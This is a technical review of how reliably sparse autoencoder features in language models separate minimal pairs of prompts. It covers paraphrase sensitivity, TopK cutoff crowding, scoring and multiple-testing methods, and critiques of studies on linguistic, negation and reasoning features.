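When Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase with the next longer one, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. They suggest that the model treats a bare noun and a described noun quite differently, and that further adjectives matter less. Another possible reason is that the first adjective puts a word like "yellow" between "a" and the noun, which would switch off any feature that responds to a noun directly after an article. Every adjective also moves the noun at least one position later.

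The TopK quota can't explain most of these losses, because the Gemma SAEs use thresholds instead and lose features at similar rates. SAEs can combine features neatly, at least on synthetic data. Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on activation vectors built from known directions, then presented two directions at once. Sufficiently wide SAEs mostly activated the features they had used for each direction alone, even with 5,000 directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. Real activations apparently contain something that this simple additive model leaves out.

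Adding an adjective changes the meaning slightly, so this experiment doesn't give a pure baseline. But it shows that the number of changed features is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. "Shovel" and "yellow shovel" mean nearly the same thing to a person, yet in a deep layer half of the noun's features may no longer be active once the adjective is added.

A separate test by Bolik and colleagues supports the same conclusion. People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, and psychologists have collected such ratings for many categories. If the overlap between active sets followed human judgments of similarity, "robin" should share more features with "bird" than "penguin" does. For most categories, the correlation between the human ranking and the ranking by feature overlap was close to zero. Rankings based on the raw activation vectors matched the human ones no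 better, so the mismatch seems to come largely from the model rather than the SAE.

Active sets contain information about broad categories, but much less about the gradations within them. Bolik and colleagues grouped words by feature overlap and compared the groups with human categories, using a score that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. At the best layer, the SAE features scored 0.22 for GPT-2 and 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.30 and 0.43 for the raw activations. In some of the larger Gemma models, the SAE features scored slightly higher than the raw activations.

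### What happens to the lost features

A feature that disappears at one layer may have been active at an earlier one. To check, Bolik and colleagues ran the same SAE on the activations of all the preceding layers. In the middle layers of the Gemma models and GPT-2, between 50% and 80% of the lost features had been active earlier in the longer phrase, usually on the noun. The figure was about 40% for Llama and 80% for Mistral 7B. This method assumes that a direction means much the same thing at different layers, and the assumption is less safe the further apart the layers are. If it holds, many lost features represent information that the model already computed at the noun, and an analyst who reads only one layer would miss it.

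Bolik and colleagues then looked at the pre-activation scores of the lost features. A score can fall because the activation no longer points along the feature's encoder direction, or because it now points the opposite way. They call a score near zero if it lies between −θ and θ, and negative if it is below −θ, where θ is the feature's own threshold in a JumpReLU SAE and 0.1 in the others. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost features that had been active earlier had near-zero scores on the noun. So the adjective mostly seems to have weakened the activation along these features' encoder directions without reversing it.

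A score near zero can still be far from the threshold, though. If a feature's threshold is 2, scores of 1.9 and −1.9 both count as near zero, but only 1.9 is just below the threshold.

Mistral and GPT-2 behaved differently, and the definition of "near zero" may be partly responsible. In Mistral, almost all of the lost features had negative scores. Its SAE uses ReLU, so all lost features have scores of zero or less, and only those with scores between −0.1 and 0 fall in the near-zero band. Whether 0.1 is small depends on how long the activation vectors are. In GPT-2, few of the lost features had negative or near-zero scores, so most presumably still had scores above 0.1 and lost their places to other features, which can happen in a TopK SAE.

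The losses may come from interference, in which adding an adjective's features accidentally lowers a noun feature's score. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by summing up to 2,000 randomly chosen feature directions, scaling the sum to the length of a noun's activation, and adding it to that activation. In the Gemma models, adding positive amounts of the directions removed about as many features as real adjectives do, but mainly in the early and middle layers, whereas real losses grow with depth. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, the random additions removed many features whether the amounts were positive or negative, although these models lose features at about the same rate as Gemma on real phrases. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference probably contributes but can't be the whole explanation. Adding a vector as long as the activation itself is also a large perturbation.

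They also doubt that absorption, where a specific feature replaces a more general one, is the main cause. The Gemma SAEs have a nested "Matryoshka" design intended to reduce absorption, yet they lose features much as the other SAEs do. However, the other SAEs, which lack this design, were trained on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. A direct test would be to train both designs on the same activations.

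### Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning

Paraphrases give a cleaner baseline because the meaning is supposed to stay the same. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) compared active sets for 300 sentences in Gemma 3 27B. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, so Karne could change every letter of a sentence without changing a word.

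The measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on either. If two sets are the same size and their overlap is J, each shares 2J/(1 + J) of its features with the other. The figures in the right-hand column are approximate because they come from applying this formula to the average overlaps.

| What differs between the two texts | Mean overlap | Share of features in common |
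|---|---|---|
| Alphabet only (Serbian) | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 | 67% |
| Alphabet, language and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 | 56% |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 | 23% |

A paraphrase therefore replaced nearly a quarter of the active features, or three or four per sentence, since these SAEs have only 10 to 20 features active at a time. Karne read the features only at the last token, which is presumably a full stop in most sentences, and this would raise the overlap somewhat. Even so, three features active on only one side of a minimal pair would be no more than an ordinary rewording produces.

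Huang and colleagues studied which features stop being active when a text is paraphrased. They asked GPT-4o to paraphrase short texts, reviewed the paraphrases by hand, and measured feature sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on the original is also active on the paraphrase. They also recorded each feature's margin, which is its score minus the cutoff it must exceed to be active. One of their tests used a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B and covered 9,174 cases in which a feature was active on an original text.

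| Margin on the original | Mean margin on the original | Mean margin on the paraphrase | Share that dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.196 | 0.10 | −0.34 | 62% |
| 0.196 to 0.546 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 48% |
| 0.546 to 1.411 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 29% |
| 1.411 to 3.131 | 2.13 | 1.68 | 11% |
| 3.131 to 7.584 | 4.70 | 3.95 | 4% |
| Above 7.584 | 16.46 | 15.50 | 2% |

These figures imply that about 24% of the active features dropped out, when each row is weighted by its number of cases. This is very close to what Karne's overlap implies for a different model.

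The two middle columns show that the average margin falls by about 0.4 in each of the first four rows. If a paraphrase only added random noise to the scores, features just above their thresholds would move up about as often as down, and the average would stay the same. The fall looks like regression to the mean. A feature that only just clears its threshold often does so because this particular wording happened to raise its score, and another wording is unlikely to raise it by as much. This matters for minimal pairs because if an analyst lists the features active on prompt A, many of the weak ones will be lower on prompt B even if the two prompts mean the same. If the list starts from B instead, many of its weak features will be lower on A.

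### Crowding at the TopK cutoff

In a TopK SAE, the cutoff is the highest score outside the top k, so it changes from one input to the next. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with 12,288 features and k = 128 on layer 8 of GPT-2. They sorted the features selected on each original text into eight equal groups by margin, which is how far a feature's score is above the cutoff. On the paraphrase, 94.1% of the features in the group nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest from it. A randomly chosen feature that dropped out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that survived about 73% of the time. At six other layers, the figure was between 75% and 85%.

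The 94.1% probably overstates how often features with nonzero activations disappear. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs, so they seem to include features that the TopK step selected but the ReLU then set to zero because their scores weren't positive. The JumpReLU figures don't have this problem and show the same pattern less steeply.

Dictionary size and k usually grow together, so Huang and colleagues varied them separately, with three sizes and three values of k. They focused on rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

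| Setting | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.645 |
| k = 64 | 0.591 |
| k = 128 | 0.497 |
| 3,072 features | 0.575 |
| 6,144 features | 0.589 |
| 12,288 features | 0.570 |

Each row for k averages over dictionary sizes, and each row for dictionary size averages over values of k. Raising k made rare features less reliable, while dictionary size made hardly any difference. As k grew, the share of inputs where the gap between the last selected feature and the next one was less than 0.01 rose from 10% to 54%. Reconstruction also improved as k grew, so choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have meant choosing the one with the least stable features.

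Between the smallest SAE with k = 32 and the largest with k = 128, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, and that of medium-frequency features fell about as much, from 0.683 to 0.617. Huang and colleagues describe the decline as a problem of rare features in particular, which these figures don't quite support. Only the common features, active on at least half of all inputs, stayed reliable, with a sensitivity of 0.956 or higher, and the largest SAE had just 24 of them. Most of the features that could separate a minimal pair are in the rare and medium-frequency groups, which became less stable.

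The sensitivity test also has a weakness, because it gives the SAEs the average activation of a whole text, while they were trained on the activations of single tokens. Such an average may not resemble any token the SAEs saw in training. A control by Huang and colleagues suggests this mismatch. They checked whether rare features, those active on at most 5% of inputs, were active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text. These features should hardly ever have been active there, but they were active 45% of the time. The averages evidently have a lot in common whatever the texts are about. The exact sensitivities may therefore not carry over to single tokens, although the link between small margins and features dropping out probably does.

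### Training an SAE to ignore rewording

If small margins cause the trouble, one could train the SAE to keep its features above the cutoff when the wording changes. Huang and colleagues add a second term to the reconstruction loss, which they call pairwise rank stabilization:

L_rank = λ × average over i of max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

The average is over the features i that are active on the original text. The score of feature i on the paraphrase is aᵢ(x′), and B(x′) is a smooth average of the R scores just below the paraphrase's cutoff, weighted towards the highest. The term is zero if aᵢ(x′) exceeds B(x′) by at least γ, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. The main version uses R = 8, γ = 0.01 and λ = 0.004.

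On 1,712 pairs not used to choose these settings, the sensitivity of rare features rose 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555. The reconstruction error barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. A blunter approach, which trained the SAE to widen the gap at the cutoff for every input, quadrupled the reconstruction error and left more than a quarter of the dictionary never active. The repair added only 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 0.929, and made no real difference in Gemma 2 9B.

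Higher sensitivity is only useful if the features still respond to the right texts. After the repair, the share of rare features that were active rose from 0.690 to 0.755 on true paraphrases, and from 0.452 to 0.507 in the control with unrelated paraphrases. The gap between the two, which measures how well the features distinguish related texts from unrelated ones, rose only from 0.238 to 0.248. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from features staying active more often in general. That would remove some false differences between two prompts, but it could also remove true ones.

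### Wider dictionaries and new examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features on new texts instead of paraphrases. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate the feature and asked it to write ten more of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. For example, if all 15 passages mention watermelons, the new ones should too, and a reliable watermelon feature should be active on all ten.

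In the JumpReLU SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the features are active, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they tested. Some features with clear descriptions were still unreliable. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

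Badly written examples from the language model can explain only a few of the failures to activate a feature. Tian and colleagues showed human judges 62 passages that had failed, mixed with real examples and unrelated texts. The judges called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and they said the same of 83% of the real examples.

These averages cover only features that passed a filter. Tian and colleagues shortened each example to the token that activated the feature and the ten tokens on either side, and kept a feature only if at least 90% of its shortened examples still activated it. This removed 51% of the features they evaluated in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. Most features in the largest SAEs therefore didn't activate reliably once the more distant text was removed. Two prompts that differ in an early sentence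 could easily have different features active much later, on words they share.

Tian and colleagues also found that SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity, whereas Huang and colleagues found that raising k lowered it. But they measured different things. Tian and colleagues included features with as few as 15 active examples in two million tokens, while even the rare features in Huang and colleagues' study were active on at least 0.5% of inputs, or about 10,000 in two million. Raising k also makes features active more often, so the group between 0.5% and 5% won't contain the same kinds of features at k = 32 and k = 128. An SAE with more active features has an advantage in a test that only measures whether a feature is active on the right texts. For someone choosing an SAE to compare prompts, the evidence against very wide dictionaries is more consistent than the evidence about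 how many features should be active.

### Checking a difference between two prompts

Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.0 and scores 1.05 on prompt A and 0.95 on prompt B. A JumpReLU SAE gives it a strength of 1.05 on A and zero on B. A 0.10 difference in score becomes a 1.05 difference in strength, and a list of active features would include the feature for A but not for B.

Looking at the pre-activations exposes this immediately. For a TopK SAE, the cutoff needs checking as well, because

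change in margin = change in score − change in cutoff

If a feature's score is the same on both prompts but the cutoff has risen, the feature dropped out of the active set because other features' scores increased. Pre-activations can also hold usable information about features that are inactive on both prompts. But almost every score changes a little when the input does, so an analyst still needs to know how large a change is normal.

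A paraphrase control helps test whether a feature responds to a change in meaning or only to a change in wording. Suppose A is "The shop closed early on Friday." and B is "The shop opened early on Friday." Replacing "closed" with "shut" in A gives a control, A′, that differs from A by one word but means nearly the same. If a feature's score changes as much between A and A′ as between A and B, the change between A and B is weak evidence that the feature represents closing as opposed to opening.

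The control edit should be about as large as the edit under study. *Sentence Smith* (2025) measures word overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average was 0.40 for a set of ChatGPT paraphrases and 0.90 for PAWS, a dataset whose paraphrases keep most of the original words. For the two sentences about the shop, it is 5/7, or 0.71. A loose ChatGPT paraphrase is therefore a much bigger edit than swapping one word, so using it as the control would overestimate ordinary variation and might lead an analyst to dismiss real differences.

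Asking a language model to change only one thing doesn't guarantee a small edit either. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemini rewrote documents to alter one chosen feature at a time. When the target was a feature for punctuation marks such as full stops and apostrophes, that feature changed by 1% on average, while the other active features changed by 22%. Rewrites aimed at a feature for full stops at the ends of sentences were more precise, changing the target by 35% and the other active features by 11%.

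Repeating the comparison with differently worded pairs helps too. If 40 features have activations near the cutoff and are each active half the time, regardless of meaning, then on a single pair about ten of them will be active on A alone and another ten on B alone. The chance that a given feature is active on A alone in all five of five independently worded pairs is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so any of the 40 would do this by accident in only about 4% of experiments. The pairs have to be worded independently because five near-copies of one sentence would repeat the same accident.

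### When a feature should respond to the wording

A feature that switches off under a paraphrase may be working correctly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest activations are consistently on the word "forever", and another that is active on "gu" at the start of unrelated words such as "guarana" and "Gucci". If a paraphrase replaces "forever" with "for all time", the first feature should switch off. A sensitivity test would count that as a failure, even though the word the feature detects is gone.

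Features of this kind may be fairly common. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that don't recur when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start often have descriptions about letter patterns, capital letters, prefixes or punctuation. That study is about retraining, not paraphrases, but features like these would be among the first to change when someone rewords a sentence.

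Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare features may legitimately encode wording, and they leave open whether the features that drop out represent concepts a person would recognise. In one of their examples, a band "transcends language" in the original and "surpasses language barriers" in the paraphrase. A feature falls from rank 128 to rank 155 and out of the top k. The change in rank alone can't show whether it was a fragile feature for the idea of music crossing borders or a sound one for the word "transcends".

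The sentences about the shop can separate these cases. A feature that is active for "closed" and "shut" but not for "opened" follows the meaning, at least in this small test, while one that is active only for "closed" follows the word. Both are real differences between A and B. An analyst studying how the model distinguishes two synonyms wants the second kind, and in that case the control has to keep the word and change something else, for example by moving "on Friday" to the front of the sentence.

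## How are the separating features found, and do they mean what their labels say?

A feature that is active on only one of two prompts may be responding to the wording, or its activation may be close to the threshold. Researchers therefore look for features that differ in the same direction across many pairs. They build matched pairs, run both sides through the SAE, score every feature, correct for the number of features tested, and check the best ones on new sentences. Most of this is quick to compute, but it's harder to make sure that the two sides differ only in the intended way. If they also differ in another way, a feature can separate them perfectly by responding to that difference instead.

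### Matched pairs

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces 50 sentence pairs for each of 145 linguistic phenomena, ranging from plural nouns to metaphor. Of these phenomena, 99 are in English and 46 in Chinese. One sentence in each pair contains the phenomenon, and the other is a minimal edit that removes it. For example, "My grandmother was a nurse" becomes "My grandmother worked as a nurse", which removes the linking verb "be".

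An earlier version of the study, *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (2025), covers 18 phenomena and usually gives two comparison sentences for each original. For "The books on the shelf are all about history", the first comparison is "The book on the shelf are all about history", which changes one word and breaks the grammar. The second, called a counterfactual sentence, also changes "are" to "is", which makes the sentence grammatical again. A feature that is active only on grammatical sentences would separate the original from the first comparison but not from the second. A feature for the word "are" would separate it only from the second, and a feature for plural nouns should separate it from both.

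Some of the counterfactual sentences differ much more from their originals. To study "of" as a marker of possession, they paired "The roof of the house was damaged in the storm" with "She is afraid of spiders". Only the word "of" stays the same, so a feature for houses or storms would also separate the two sentences. These incidental differences should average out over many pairs, unless the sentences with the phenomenon tend to share a topic.

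The analyst then runs both sentences through the model and records every feature's value, either at matched tokens or pooled over each sentence.

### Three ways to score a feature

For one feature and n pairs, let δ_p be the feature's value on side A of pair p minus its value on side B. The simplest score is the mean difference:

D = (1/n) Σ_p δ_p

Jing and colleagues first compute each feature's mean difference in activation across the pairs, then discard the three quarters of features with the smallest absolute mean differences. This favours features with large activations. A feature that rises from 0 to 10 on 5% of the pairs and doesn't change on the rest has a mean difference of 0.5, so it ranks above a feature that rises from 0 to 0.3 on every pair.

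Cohen's d corrects for scale by dividing the difference between the two averages by the pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean_A − mean_B) / s_pooled

s_pooled² = [(n_A − 1) s_A² + (n_B − 1) s_B²] / (n_A + n_B − 2)

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But this formula ignores how the sentences are paired. Suppose a feature has the values 2.2, 4.8, 8.1 and 10.9 on side A of four pairs, and 1, 4, 7 and 10 on side B. It is about 1 higher on side A in every pair, yet d is only 0.26 because the feature varies so much between pairs. Dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation of the δ_p instead gives 5.5. This paired version is usually the better choice for minimal pairs.

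A third kind of score uses only whether the feature is active. Let P_A be the share of sentences with the phenomenon on which the feature is active, and P_B the share without it. In the first version of their study, Jing and colleagues define

PS = (P_A − P_B) / (1 − P_B)

PN = (P_A − P_B) / P_A

FRC = 2 PS PN / (PS + PN)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) measures how reliably adding the phenomenon switches the feature on, and the probability of necessity (PN) measures how reliably removing it switches the feature off. Feature representation confidence (FRC) is high only if both are high. A feature that is active on 90% of sentences with the phenomenon and 10% of those without it scores 0.89 on all three. But these scores depend only on whether a feature is active, not how strongly, so they don't reflect the change when an always-active feature drops from 3.0 to 1.0 without the phenomenon.

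The later version counts a feature as on when its value is at least its median over the corpus. A feature that is inactive on more than half of the sentences has a median of zero, so the rule, taken literally, would count it as on for every sentence. The actual calculation presumably differs.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

One widely used SAE for GPT-2 has 24,576 features. If none of them responded to a distinction, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 1,200 false positives. Holm's correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/24,576, the next with 0.05/24,575, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%.

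The correction also sets a minimum number of pairs. Suppose an analyst counts only how often a feature is higher on side A. If the feature is equally likely to be higher on either side, the chance that all n pairs differ in the same direction is 2^(1−n), which is below 0.05/24,576 only when n is at least 20. Pairs in which the feature is zero on both sides don't count toward n, so a feature that is active in only 15 of 50 pairs can't pass, even if it is higher on side A in all 15.

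Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a less strict standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected features. The method creates a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. A classifier then learns from the features and knockoffs together, and each feature j gets the score

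W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

where β_j and β̃_j are the classifier's weights for the feature and its knockoff. A useless feature is equally likely to have a positive or a negative score, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. The threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features in Pythia-70M as informative about whether a film review is positive. Under the formula, at most 11 features can have had equally large negative scores.

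Enkhbayar chose those 512 from a dictionary of 32,768 by taking the features with the highest average activation, because the method needs more texts than features. That filter could easily remove the weak or rare features that separate similar inputs. Even among the ten best features that passed it, two were active on only about 5% and 7% of the reviews. Because of its L1 penalty, the classifier also tends to keep one of several similar features and drop the rest, so a rejected feature may still respond to sentiment. Enkhbayar therefore goes too far in describing the 383 rejected features as noise or spurious correlations.

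Picking the best of thousands of features also exaggerates its score. With 50 pairs and 24,576 features that vary only by chance, the highest paired score would be around 0.6, which would normally count as a medium effect. But that feature's expected score on new pairs would be zero. The new pairs should also use new words and templates, as Delisle and Tan's did, because a feature tied to one word or phrase will score high again if the new pairs contain it.

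### What LinguaLens found

Jing and colleagues searched all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with public TopK SAEs. For each phenomenon and layer, they took the ten features with the highest FRC and asked GPT-4o to judge from the activations whether each represented the phenomenon. The average FRC of the accepted features ranged from 0.75 to 0.82 across the four areas of English they studied (morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics), and from 0.64 to 0.86 for Chinese. They appear to have selected and scored the features on the same 50 pairs, so these averages are probably somewhat too high.

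Three linguists checked a sample of 290 candidates. They accepted 120 of the 130 that GPT-4o had accepted, plus one that it had rejected. By these counts the linguists were stricter than GPT-4o, although Jing and colleagues describe them as more lenient. The linguists judged the same activation patterns as GPT-4o, so their agreement doesn't show that a label would be accurate on new text.

A better test compares sentences that contain the phenomenon with similar sentences that don't. A feature for the past tense was active on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of 80 sentences with words ending in "-ing". The result was the same for words ending in "-er", "-less" and "-ness". A feature for intransitive verbs was active on 74 of 80 sentences with such verbs and on none with transitive or linking verbs.

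Zero may not mean that a feature is completely inactive, however. In the first version, Jing and colleagues ignore activations below a fifth of a feature's maximum when they compute PN. Their feature for similes has a strength of 3.29 on "like" in a sentence about eyes sparkling like stars, and 0.56 on "like" in "He looks like his father". Their scoring treats the feature as inactive in the second sentence. The feature distinguishes a simile from an ordinary comparison by its strength, so an analyst with only the list of active features would see it for both sentences.

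The first version also reports the ranks of three of these features at layer 26, in datasets of sentences that contain the phenomenon. The researchers computed the ranks in the last two columns after removing 42 background features that are active on almost any kind of sentence.

| Feature | By total activation | By share of sentences | By total activation, background removed | By share of sentences, background removed |
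|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simile | 1,135th | 29th | 1,121st | 13th |
| Metaphor | 1,257th | 87th | 1,242nd | 50th |
| Politeness | 115th | 12th | 111th | 6th |

Even when every sentence contained a simile, more than a thousand features had a higher total activation than the simile feature, so anyone reading down a list ranked this way would almost certainly give up before reaching it. But total activation tends to be higher for features that are active throughout a sentence, so the simile feature could rank much higher on the word "like" itself. Neither version reports its rank there.

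### Do these features affect what the model writes?

To test whether the features influence the model, Jing and colleagues set their values to 10 or 0 while Llama generated text. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent in the text. They did the same with randomly chosen features, because any intervention can change the text.

| Phenomenon | More prominent at 10 (random features) | Less prominent at 0 (random features) | FIC |
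|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 60% (32%) | 44% (20%) | 46.9 |
| Linking verb | 52% (24%) | 48% (40%) | 22.9 |
| Causality | 32% (20%) | 40% (36%) | 12.0 |
| Past tense | 12% (4%) | 48% (44%) | 8.3 |
| Simile | 72% (52%) | 48% (52%) | 6.9 |

FIC, or feature intervention confidence, combines the two effects. If T is the success rate with the chosen feature and C the rate with random ones, then

E_enhance = (T − C) / (1 − C)

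E_ablate = (T − C) / T

and FIC is their harmonic mean, as a percentage. For politeness, the two effects are 0.28/0.68 = 0.41 and 0.24/0.44 = 0.55, which gives 46.9%.

Jing and colleagues conclude that all the features have clear causal effects, but the table doesn't support this. They ran 50 trials per feature. If the controls had as many, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Only politeness has a larger gap in both directions. Removing the simile feature worked less well than removing random ones. The FIC formula replaces a negative effect with half its absolute value, so this failure still adds to the score.

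They suggest that other features make up for the one they remove. But when they changed up to four related features at once for similes and politeness, the effect hardly grew relative to the controls.

### Features for ungrammatical sentences

Linguists have long used minimal pairs to test grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". BLiMP is a large collection of such pairs covering 13 phenomena. Hardy and Padó (2026) used BLiMP in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* to look for features that detect grammatical errors. They studied GPT-2 small, three Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models, with SAEs at four depths in each. The SAEs were TopK for GPT-2 and Qwen and Matryoshka for Gemma.

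Their score for feature j is the mean difference over all pairs and token positions:

Φ_j = average of (f_bad,j − f_good,j)

They set the features with the highest scores to zero and measured the change in each sentence's log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives its tokens. For GPT-2 they removed 15 features at a time. If these features detect errors, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more likely and leave grammatical ones alone. Hardy and Padó turned this into three criteria, which have to hold at the same layer:

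1. Ungrammatical sentences become more likely, and by more than when random features are removed.
2. The average change for grammatical sentences is below 0.05 and doesn't differ significantly from the change with random features.
3. The effect favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones.

The first criterion held in 61 of the 78 combinations of six models and 13 phenomena, the second in 19 and the third in 30. All three held in four combinations, and only one of those, in GPT-2, was statistically significant. No feature worked across all the phenomena. Hardy and Padó conclude that high-scoring features often carry information about how natural a sentence is in general.

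Their detailed results for GPT-2 show why. The numbers are average changes in log-likelihood, with the changes for random features in brackets.

| Phenomenon | Ungrammatical sentences | Grammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap dependencies (links between words like "who" and the gap they fill) | +0.594 (+0.048) | +0.204 (+0.037) |
| Quantifiers | +0.439 (−0.052) | +0.129 (−0.050) |
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.263 (−0.021) | +0.229 (−0.022) |
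| Determiner-noun agreement | +0.185 (+0.025) | +0.046 (+0.018) |
| Irregular forms | +0.084 (+0.033) | +0.016 (+0.029) |

For subject-verb agreement, removing the features helped grammatical and ungrammatical sentences about equally, so these features are very unlikely to be error detectors. The effect was far more selective for quantifiers and filler-gap dependencies. In 12 of the 13 phenomena, removal favoured the ungrammatical sentences at least slightly.

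The criteria make the results look worse than they are. The third criterion tests whether the ungrammatical sentence is more likely than the grammatical one after the features are removed, not how much each sentence's likelihood changed, so the result depends heavily on how likely each was beforehand. Determiner-noun agreement fails this test, although the ungrammatical sentences gained four times as much as the grammatical ones. The second criterion can also reject features for disturbing grammatical sentences too little. For irregular forms, removing the chosen features changed grammatical sentences less on average than removing random ones did, but the features failed because the difference was significant. These results are good evidence against a general error detector, but weaker evidence against features that partly specialise in one kind of error.

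Hardy and Padó rank features by the difference between the two sides and don't report where they stand by activation strength.

### Negation with invented words

Negation is a good test of whether a feature represents meaning, because a language can express it in many ways. In a 2026 workshop study, *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues used sentences with invented words, so that prior knowledge about real things couldn't help the model. GPT-2 small performed close to chance on their synthetic logic tasks, so they concentrated on Gemma 2 27B.

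A small set of features at layer 10 was active for "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-". Intervening on these features could reverse the model's logical state. Removing features in early layers also reduced later representations by about 40%. The abstract doesn't give the number of features, the type of SAE, a standardised effect size or the features' ranks by activation strength.

Using four negators rules out a feature for a single word such as "no", but not a feature for negative words in general, which would be active on all four without representing what negation does to a sentence. Double negatives could help to distinguish a feature for negative words from one for whether the whole statement is negative. In "It never fails", the two negative words cancel out. The first feature should be active on both words, while the second should be weak by the end of the sentence.

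### The feature that predicted failure

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, compared prompts on which GPT-2 small succeeded at indirect-object identification with prompts on which it failed. For example, after reading that John and Mary went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, the model should answer "Mary". It got 239 of 300 prompts right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged each feature's values over the last three tokens at layer 8, then computed Cohen's d and a Holm-corrected p-value for all 24,576 features.

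Of these features, 146 passed the correction and 105 had an effect size above 0.8. The best one, with d = 2.93, had an average strength of 10.3 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. Its automatically written label was about cryptographic keys.

The feature was responding to the word "keys". Each prompt mentioned one of eight objects, and in 45 prompts the object was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 but on only 19 of the other 255. The Holm correction couldn't detect this, because the feature's association with failure wasn't due to chance.

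When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis without the "keys" prompts, only five features passed the correction, and the largest effect size fell to about 1.4. Part of this drop occurred because only 19 failures remained, but most of the 146 features probably responded to the same word.

They also removed the best feature from the activations. If that feature caused the failures, accuracy on the "keys" prompts should have risen. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. The word "keys" clearly matters, so the cause may involve other features or lie in an earlier layer. Another possibility, which they don't discuss, is that GPT-2 continues with "the" because people often write "the keys to the car" or "the keys to the house". That would count as a failure because "the" isn't a name.

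In five runs of the study with prompts from different random seeds, the original best feature came first only once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi treat this as a warning against trusting any single feature. The result is less worrying than it seems, because the features that came first in the other four runs were all in the original top ten, with effect sizes between 2.78 and 2.90. Several features apparently track the word almost equally well, so small changes in the sample decide which comes first.

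Those near-ties also show that effect size depends little on strength. The second-best feature had nearly the same effect size as the best, but its average strength on failed prompts was 0.76, compared with 10.3 for the best. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report where either feature ranks among all the active features on a prompt.

### Features for reasoning

Many researchers have looked for reasoning features by comparing ordinary text with text in which a model works through a problem. The two differ in much more than reasoning. Step-by-step solutions are full of words like "wait" and "let", and a feature that detects any one of these words would separate the two sets.

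Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They used Gemma and Llama models and a DeepSeek model derived from Llama. Most of their main results came from Gemma 3 SAEs with 16,384 features. They cut the texts into pieces of 64 tokens, took each feature's maximum activation in each piece, and kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d. In the main experiments, these features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04.

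They then took the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. In different versions, they put three tokens at the start, scattered them, replaced random words with them, or added short phrases. Depending on the combination, this noticeably activated between 45% and 90% of the features. The 90% figure is a little inflated because it includes small effects and counts only the most successful kind of insertion for each feature. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% of features showed a large effect.

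Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what it detected and then looked for counterexamples. It wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning in ways that should not. The first kind of example counted if the feature's activation reached half of its previous maximum, and the second if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three examples of each kind. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook.

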